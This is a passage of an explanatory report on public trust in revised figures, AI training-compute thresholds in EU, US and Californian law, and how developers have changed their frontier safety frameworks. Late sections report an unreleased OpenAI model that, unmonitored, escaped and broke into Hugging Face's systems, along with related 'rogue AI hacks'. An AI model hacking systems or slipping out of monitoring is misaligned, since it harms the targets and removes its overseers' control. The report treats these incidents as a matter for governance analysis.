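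In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source, whether the figure was a current death rate or a forecast.

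Some loss of trust in a number is reasonable, because a figure that could be 10% or 34% is less reliable than one that is certainly 17%. But people do not seem to react much to the width of the range. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled it, participants did not see the number as significantly more uncertain, perhaps because nobody had told them what a normal range looked like.

Other experiments are less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. Earlier American work by Johnson and Slovic, which *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, is closer to setting limits because it concerned environmental health risks. In the first study, most participants thought a range made the government seem honest. In a follow-up, participants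 were evenly split on the government's honesty, and about a third thought the range made it look less competent.

### When new evidence contradicts the announcement

In all these experiments, people reacted to a single figure that never changed. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested how people react when the figure is revised. In November 2020, before the effectiveness of the COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read a confident statement that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that the most reliable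 new research put the figure closer to 40%.

Before the new research, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell further in the group that had read the confident statement, with a *d* of 0.34 for the difference in the size of the fall (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). Trust fell less after the cautious announcement even though it had also been wrong, since 40% lies outside its range of 50% to 70%.

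After the contrary evidence, the confident group trusted the representative clearly less than the cautious group did, but its willingness to be vaccinated was only slightly lower (*d* = 0.20), and that gap could be due to chance. The wording of the announcement mattered less than the bad news itself, which made both groups much less willing.

Unlike the confident version, the cautious one gave a range, explained why the estimate was imprecise, admitted that there might be unknowns and made weaker promises. Any of these differences could have protected the representative, and the researchers say they cannot separate their effects. The sample was also young, with an average age of 35, and 71% female.

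*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports a similar trade-off over time, based on five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise short-term support for policies based on them, but a later reversal could wipe out the gain or even reduce trust in science. Unlike Batteux and colleagues, Kreps and Kriner found that stressing the uncertainty could also reduce trust from the start, at least in some contexts. They also varied who criticised the science, and criticism from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans. The effect of admitting uncertainty may therefore depend partly on who uses the admission to criticise the science, which an experiment with a single official and no opponents cannot test.

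### Three things people call trust

People can believe a figure, trust the institution behind it and follow its advice in any combination. In the experiments on ranges, trust in the number fell slightly while trust in the source hardly moved. In the vaccine experiment, the wording affected people's trust in the representative more than their willingness to be vaccinated. In earlier work on investment forecasts by three of the same researchers, people trusted a forecaster less if he had hidden the uncertainty and then turned out to be wrong, but they did not pull out of the investment.

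When people lose trust, they often blame the way officials communicated. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and 61% felt that important information was missing. These reasons are self-reported by people selected for their hesitancy, and some may have become sceptical before they found reasons for it.

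### Which practices have evidence behind them

Advice on keeping public trust goes well beyond what these experiments tested.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give a numerical range | Tested repeatedly; little or no loss of trust in the source in most experiments |
| Warn that a figure is likely to be revised | Tested on British economic statistics; no effect on trust in the source |
| Admit uncertainty before contrary evidence appears | Tested by Batteux and colleagues; a smaller fall in trust |
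| Explain why an estimate is imprecise | Tested only together with other changes |
| Explain why a limit has changed | Recommended |
| Say in advance what evidence would change it | Recommended |
| Fixed review dates, independent panels, published dissent | Recommended; supported by individual cases |

The test on economic statistics, which Kerr and colleagues cite, is the closest of these to a regulator announcing a future review. Participants read an estimate of the size of the British economy, some with a note that it would probably be revised as more information arrived. The note did not lower trust in the source, but participants never saw a revised figure, so the test could not show whether the warning would reduce any loss of trust after a revision.

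*From perception to action in public health emergencies*, a 2026 proposal for public health agencies, recommends that officials explain the evidence behind each change and say beforehand what would trigger another. It also advises them to separate what the evidence shows from what they recommend, so that people can see why two authorities might draw different conclusions from the same facts. A 2025 commentary, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, advises communicators to present uncertainty as normal without misstating it. Both give sensible reasons for their advice, but neither tested it. American agencies must give reasons for a change if someone challenges it in court, whether or not this increases trust.

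The experiments by Batteux, Kerr and van der Bles provide little evidence about how admitting a mistake affects trust, because no official in them said that an earlier figure had been wrong. Batteux's participants learned of the lower figure by reading the research themselves, which may have made the representative look evasive. A regulator who revises a limit usually announces the change, and might get credit for honesty or blame for the original error.

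Fixed review dates, independent panels and published dissent are harder to test this way because they work over years. The arsenic panels helped an agency end a dispute, and the five dissenters on the 2014 blood pressure panel gave later critics a reasoned argument to use. But neither example includes a measure of public trust before and after.

### From online surveys to real regulators

Participants in these experiments spend a few minutes on one short text. In Batteux's study, the contrary evidence arrived after an imaginary week, so participants had no time to forget the first announcement. In reality, many people would not notice that a new figure contradicted an old one unless the news media reminded them. Others would notice repeated changes. The United States, for example, has lowered its threshold for lead in children's blood six times. The researchers exposed participants to only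 one contradiction and warn that repeated ones may have a larger effect.

The figures in the experiments were also mostly estimates of facts, such as an unemployment rate or the effectiveness of a vaccine. A limit combines such an estimate with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and at what cost. The arsenic limit stayed at 10 when the estimated risk rose, and a resident could accept the new estimate but still distrust the decision. Publishing a range for the cancer risk would not reassure someone who thinks the agency gave too much weight to the water companies' bills.

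Distrust affects compliance with advice more directly than compliance with an enforceable limit. A person can refuse a vaccine, and a parent can ignore advice to have a child's blood tested again, but a water company has to meet the arsenic limit whatever its customers or managers think of the EPA. Distrust can still weaken a limit that someone has to choose to adopt. When the earthquake values in American building codes kept changing, some local governments skipped an edition because they expected the requirements to fall again.

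## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Legislators who wanted to regulate the most dangerous AI models used training compute as a proxy for danger. They wanted rules that would apply before a model reached the public, and they had no measurement comparable to those for arsenic in drinking water. A water company can measure the arsenic in its supply, and toxicologists can estimate the harm it does. Training compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications.

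The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California set one ten times higher, at 10^26. Since 2023 developers have found ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They have also used far more compute for their largest models, which is a reason to raise it. In November 2026 a proposal by the AI company Anthropic to use 10^25 in American federal law drew the objection that it would burden small developers.

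### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers train a model by feeding it examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Using more parameters and more examples requires more arithmetic, or compute, and usually produces a more capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models. Those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text.

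Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts companies with little money.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

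training compute = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Both figures are above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

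An outsider who doesn't know those details can estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips at 40% of each chip's peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 days and California's threshold of 10^26 after about 145. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, reaching the European threshold costs about $14 million and reaching California's costs about $140 million.

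Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by a factor of two. A model at 7 × 10^24 by one method could therefore be at 1.4 × 10^25 by the other, which is above the European threshold. They also note that compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks much better than its performance on any single task. That is a serious weakness in a safety rule, because lawmakers worry about particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

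### Who can change each threshold

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, AI laws and codes impose similar requirements but cover different companies and models. They also differ in who can revise their training-compute thresholds.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were interim, and the order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any planned revision had taken place.

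Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments block it within three months, or six if they extend the period.

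California's legislature first tried to let the state's Government Operations Agency set compute thresholds by regulation, through the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The bill would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, but it had no comparable formula for compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and justify any material change to it. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents'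 concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology reports every year on whether the scope should change, and the legislature decides.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that its scope may become too narrow. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

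US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal evaluation programme in 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26. Under their bill, only Congress could change the threshold.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Commerce Secretary | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Law |
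| California SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | State legislature, after yearly advice | Law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Congress | Proposed |

SB 53 has much of what McCray and colleagues looked for in planned adaptation. It commits the state to a yearly review, keeps the department that assesses the evidence separate from the legislators who decide, and produces new evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to learn about AI risks from companies' own disclosures before writing stricter rules. The report treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle.

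Leaving the decision to a legislature delays it. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about 50% during the EU's three-month objection period, and fivefold while a bill spends a year in Congress.

When an agency can revise the thresholds, companies cannot be sure whom the law will cover next year. This concern came up with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would turn much of SB 53's approach into federal law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, reports that the first analysis he saw accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI, but condemned it because a regulator could move the thresholds. He thinks no law could satisfy this objection, because a law can't both guarantee that it will never restrict open models and deal with catastrophic risks from them.

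The objection is reasonable as a request for limits on the regulator. Under *State Farm* and *Fox*, a federal agency that lowered a threshold would normally have to give reasons that could survive a court challenge. A notice period would also protect a company that had begun training under the old threshold.

### What three years do to a fixed number

Take an ability that required 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and suppose that training becomes three times as efficient every year. By 2026 the same ability requires:

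10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose also that the largest training runs used about 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and grew fivefold every year. By 2026 they use:

10^25 × 5^3 = 10^25 × 125 ≈ 10^27 FLOP

On these assumptions, a developer in 2026 can match the best models of 2023 with about 4% of the compute that triggers the European rules. At $2 per chip-hour, that compute costs about half a million dollars. A model just over the European threshold of 10^25 operations uses less than 1% of the compute of the largest models. The fixed threshold therefore excludes small models with the level of ability it originally corresponded to, and includes others that are far behind the frontier.

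New models trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP are also more capable each year. One trained in 2026 can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so comparing its compute with that of 2023 models could overstate the gap between it and the largest models.

Both growth rates are uncertain, and small differences compound:

| Yearly growth factor | Compute needed in 2026 for the 2023 ability, if efficiency grows at this rate | Largest training run in 2026, if compute grows at this rate |
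|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Erben and colleagues cite a four- to fivefold annual increase in the training compute of notable models between 2018 and 2024. Over three years, the higher rate would produce about twice as much compute as the lower one. The trend could slow, since each step costs several times as much as the one before.

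Efficiency is much harder to measure. A researcher would have to train large models repeatedly, with and without each improvement, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly. Erben and colleagues judge, with high uncertainty, that compute has been growing faster than efficiency. In the table, changing the yearly efficiency gain from twofold to fivefold changes the answer by a factor of about 16.

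### Compute spent when a model is used

The legal total counts training compute, but a model also uses compute every time it answers a question. Newer "reasoning" models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and often solve harder problems when they can write more.

Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about 8 × 10^16 for one that includes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute is the same in both cases. A customer with a large budget may get better results from a model than the developer's tests did, and none of the extra compute counts towards the threshold.

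The distinction between training and use is also becoming less clear. A developer can train one model on practice problems and solutions written by another. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, count compute used in activities intended to improve a model before its release. That could include generating the practice material, but a regulator would then need to know how much compute this took, perhaps at another company. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, unless a clear rule excludes it. They warn that any definition will encourage developers to design around it.

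Late stages of training raise a related problem, because a developer can improve an existing model with comparatively little further training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this stage to strengthen its reasoning. If companies came to rely on such improvements and stopped training larger models from scratch, abilities could rise while total compute hardly changed. Erben and colleagues say this would invalidate compute thresholds entirely. They saw no sign of this in their data on compute growth, but they also say the link between compute and ability has weakened.

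### The Joint Research Centre study's scheme

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. If regulators want to catch every model with a certain ability, they have to lower the number as training becomes more efficient. If they want to examine the leading models and learn what is coming, they have to raise it as training runs grow.

Erben and colleagues favour monitoring frontier models and suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They forecast that anywhere from 25 to 2,007 models could be above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026, which makes the workload hard to plan for.

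Under the proposal, the regulator would review the threshold twice a year after that increase. It would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. Since the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles every six months, the threshold would have to allow for that growth until the next review. Training usually takes two to six months, so the regulator could also publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds to help companies avoid an unexpected change partway through a run. An emergency procedure would deal with sudden breakthroughs.

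They also considered a formula that sets the threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run. Like CDC's percentile for lead, this threshold would be relative, depending on how models compare with each other and not on the harm they could do. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. A run ten times as large would raise it to 10^27, even if the models below the threshold had become no safer. Companies would find it hard to plan, and a leading developer could influence the number by choosing what to disclose. The formula also ignores gains in efficiency.

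The study's summary recommends the twice-yearly reviews, but its discussion leans towards a permanent expert body that assesses the evidence continuously. The two are compatible, since the same body could run the scheduled reviews and act between them when necessary. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They would rather use other legal powers when dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

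The advisers who recommend 10^26 FLOP base their case heavily on how many models the regulator has the staff to examine. This is a sensible constraint, but it doesn't show that a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is safe. They acknowledge that how a model's ability relates to systemic risk is poorly understood. They also say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, which supports frequent review.

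Industry has asked for 10^26 too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, so procedure alone cannot explain the delay. Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. If the threshold rose, companies that had prepared to comply at 10^25 would also have spent money on duties they no longer had.

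### The American dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold. In June 2026 it published a framework for federal regulation that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The rules would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

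As early as September 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic asked for the law's compute threshold to cover more models in future, La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* recounts that the company later circulated a draft federal bill, which its head of federal affairs called a translation of the June framework.

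On 30 November David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued it would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that large laboratories could absorb more easily. He pointed out that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

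That figure agrees with the fivefold growth calculation. But if some models trained with much less compute are nearly as capable as the largest, Sacks's hundredfold gap in compute overstates the gap in risk.

Sacks's point about cost is strongest against a rule based only on compute. Preparing a safety report or hiring an evaluator would take a much larger share of income at a company with 30 employees than at Anthropic. But Anthropic's June framework would exempt the smaller company unless it also exceeded one of the financial limits. A developer with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending could train a model at 10^26 FLOP and remain exempt. As an objection to that framework, Sacks's argument therefore applies mainly to companies near the financial limits, or to a later revision that drops those limits. It applies more directly to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which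 has no revenue test.

### Alternatives to compute

Revenue and research spending are easy to audit and remain meaningful as training becomes more efficient. They also reflect a company's ability to pay for compliance. The FRONTIER Act uses them to determine who faces its strictest duties, and according to Mowshowitz, its full licensing scheme applies only above very large revenue and spending thresholds.

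But a company's income is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. On the assumptions above, half a million dollars buys enough compute to match the best models of 2023, and a well-funded start-up with no revenue could buy much more. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during negotiations, which spared more companies without any finding that their models were safer. Financial tests are better for deciding who should bear the heavier duties than for finding every dangerous model.

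Regulators can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. This could cover small, capable models that the compute threshold misses. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that it poses no such risk.

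Capability testing can't entirely replace a compute threshold, because someone has to choose which models to test. Testing also happens after the developer has paid for training, and possibly after someone has stolen or misused the model. Later improvements to the model, or more computation for each answer, can make earlier results obsolete. Training compute works better as an early filter for choosing which models to examine, and regulators can then use capability tests to decide what happens next.

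Executive Order 14409 instead assesses capability with a classified benchmark. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret if they concern weapons or cyberattacks, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models specifically to pass. But a developer can't predict its result on a secret test as easily as it can predict its training compute, and the public can't tell when officials have made the benchmark stricter or looser. Officials could reduce the second problem by announcing and explaining each revision, and by letting independent reviewers with security clearance compare the old and new versions.

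California may add another kind of compute threshold. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not applied to the hacking by OpenAI's systems, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. In November, a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and have the power to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

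Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. Developers would also have to disclose how much they use for that purpose, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Existing thresholds mostly leave out this compute, because much of it goes to running finished models, which write code and plan experiments. A regulator would have to separate that work from a company's ordinary use of the same models on the same chips. Neither measure is law, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

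## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Regulators can use training compute to choose which models to examine, but deciding whether one of those models is too dangerous to release requires a capability threshold. Developers have written most of these thresholds themselves, in published policies called safety frameworks, and can revise them without anyone else's permission. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. For the revisions that developers published an account of, those accounts clearly identified only 36% of the significant changes.

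### How a framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a typical process. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack, and identify the minimum abilities it would need. Those abilities define a "critical capability level". Staff test each new frontier model for these abilities before release. They aim to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, so that the tests do not understate what users could do with it.

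The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level because a model may improve before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold. When a model reaches the critical level, the company prepares a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

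Most capability thresholds are written as descriptions rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Testers can score a model on particular tasks, but the scores are only a proxy for that ability. The company chooses the tests and decides which scores amount to "significant" help.

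*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, so a company that tests carefully but writes little down would score badly.

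### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a framework. The policy matched rising levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

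Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with narrower promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

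- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match their level of protection before going ahead.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close to building such a model and one of them is careless. Anthropic argues that pausing alone in that situation could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and cautious ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Version 3.1, released in April, states more clearly that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should.

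In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had rewritten the framework because its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, governments had moved slowly on safety, and no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. On the last point, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model from the world's most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

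Biological risk from AI models is hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most of the company's quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are also available.

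This kind of uncertainty doesn't by itself favour a looser rule. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. Competition explains the change better. In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also says it knew from the start that the later safeguards would probably be beyond any single company, and had hoped governments would help by then. It had become less hopeful about governments and competitors, but had found no evidence that the models were less dangerous.

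Anthropic removed the cyber category with less explanation. Version 2.2 of its framework listed cyber operations among the capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no finished threshold. Version 3.0 has no such list, and its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Zhu found no mention of the list's removal in Anthropic's account of the revision. Six months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capability.

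Other parts of version 3.0 are more demanding. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must sometimes appoint outside experts to review it. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, though it says the goals are not firm commitments. Zhu counted 26 new commitments in version 3.0, along with 56 that Anthropic had weakened, removed or moved to another document.

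Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. McCray and colleagues found that the strongest cases of planned adaptation separate assessing evidence from choosing the rule. Anthropic's policy lacks this separation because the two executives who propose changes also usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, making five in under five months.

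### DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind's second framework, from February 2025, included a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. In version 3.0, published that September, the model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates".

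The revision removed the example of a doubling, which had given readers an idea of what "substantially" meant. It also removed the fixed dates that had set the baseline. If a measure of AI progress rose by 10 points a year in 2020–2024 and by 15 in 2025, a doubling would be 20 points a year from the old baseline but 30 from 2025. Finally, the revision removed the word "can", which had covered a model able to speed up research even if nobody had yet used it that way.

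Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the revision for DeepMind in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. They did not mention the doubling or the dates, and they cited no new evidence about the pace of AI research. They gave no specific reason for the revision, so difficulty of measurement is only a plausible guess.

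Anthropic's experience shows why such a number is hard to use. Its threshold of two years' progress in one also amounts to a doubling, and Anthropic (2026) had to clarify within six weeks what was supposed to double. The company meant the rate at which AI capabilities improve, but the wording could also have referred to researchers' productivity. Productivity could double without doubling the rate of improvement if progress also depends on how many chips researchers have. As with blood pressure, a threshold is incomplete until someone says how to measure it. DeepMind deleted its number, while Anthropic kept its number and defined it more precisely.

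In version 3.0, DeepMind also added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also began requiring safety cases for some large internal deployments. In April 2026, version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, judged that update an improvement overall, but criticised its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

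Other developers have removed numbers too. Zhu's examples include these:

| Developer and revision | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (which also counts gains in efficiency) or six months of improvements | A risk report every three to six months |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company, July 2026 | Quarterly tests, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Separate criteria for context, use and impact |
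| xAI, June 2026 | Deployment acceptable if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | A judgement on whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security |

Some of the old numerical thresholds had little justification. A model that lied 49% of the time on an honesty test would have met xAI's threshold. But an outsider could check that result and criticise the threshold as too lax, which is harder to do with a judgement that each risk is acceptable.

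### OpenAI's second framework and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI published a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm and concentrates on three areas. This focus reflects the framework's purpose and isn't evidence that AI had become less persuasive.

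Five months later, DeepMind added its threshold for the same kind of risk. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation among other areas. OpenAI wrote this document to meet regulatory obligations and kept it separate from the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's second framework explicitly accounts for competition. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not increase the overall level of risk. DeepMind made a similar allowance in version 3.0 of its framework. According to DeepMind's current framework, releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards.

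Each such decision may be reasonable alone, but if all companies measure their own risk against what their competitors have already released, they can use one careless release to justify several more. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. As a partial check, Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on such a comparison, and the company must explain the comparison in its risk report.

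Incidents in 2026 led OpenAI to start revising its Preparedness Framework again, a rewrite it announced on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models.

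The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The company required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, though it adds about 20% to the computing they need. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI also isolated test systems more strictly and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on hold.

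Unlike the changes to Anthropic's pause pledge and DeepMind's research threshold, this revision was clearly prompted by new evidence of danger. Because it came after the harm, it would not count as planned adaptation under McCray and colleagues' definition. When Zhu compiled the published frameworks in September, OpenAI's latest Preparedness Framework was still the April 2025 version.

### How Zhu measured silent changes

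Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had at least two numbered or dated versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment, producing 710 entries. Commitments ranged from promises that the company "must" do something to statements that it "may" do so.

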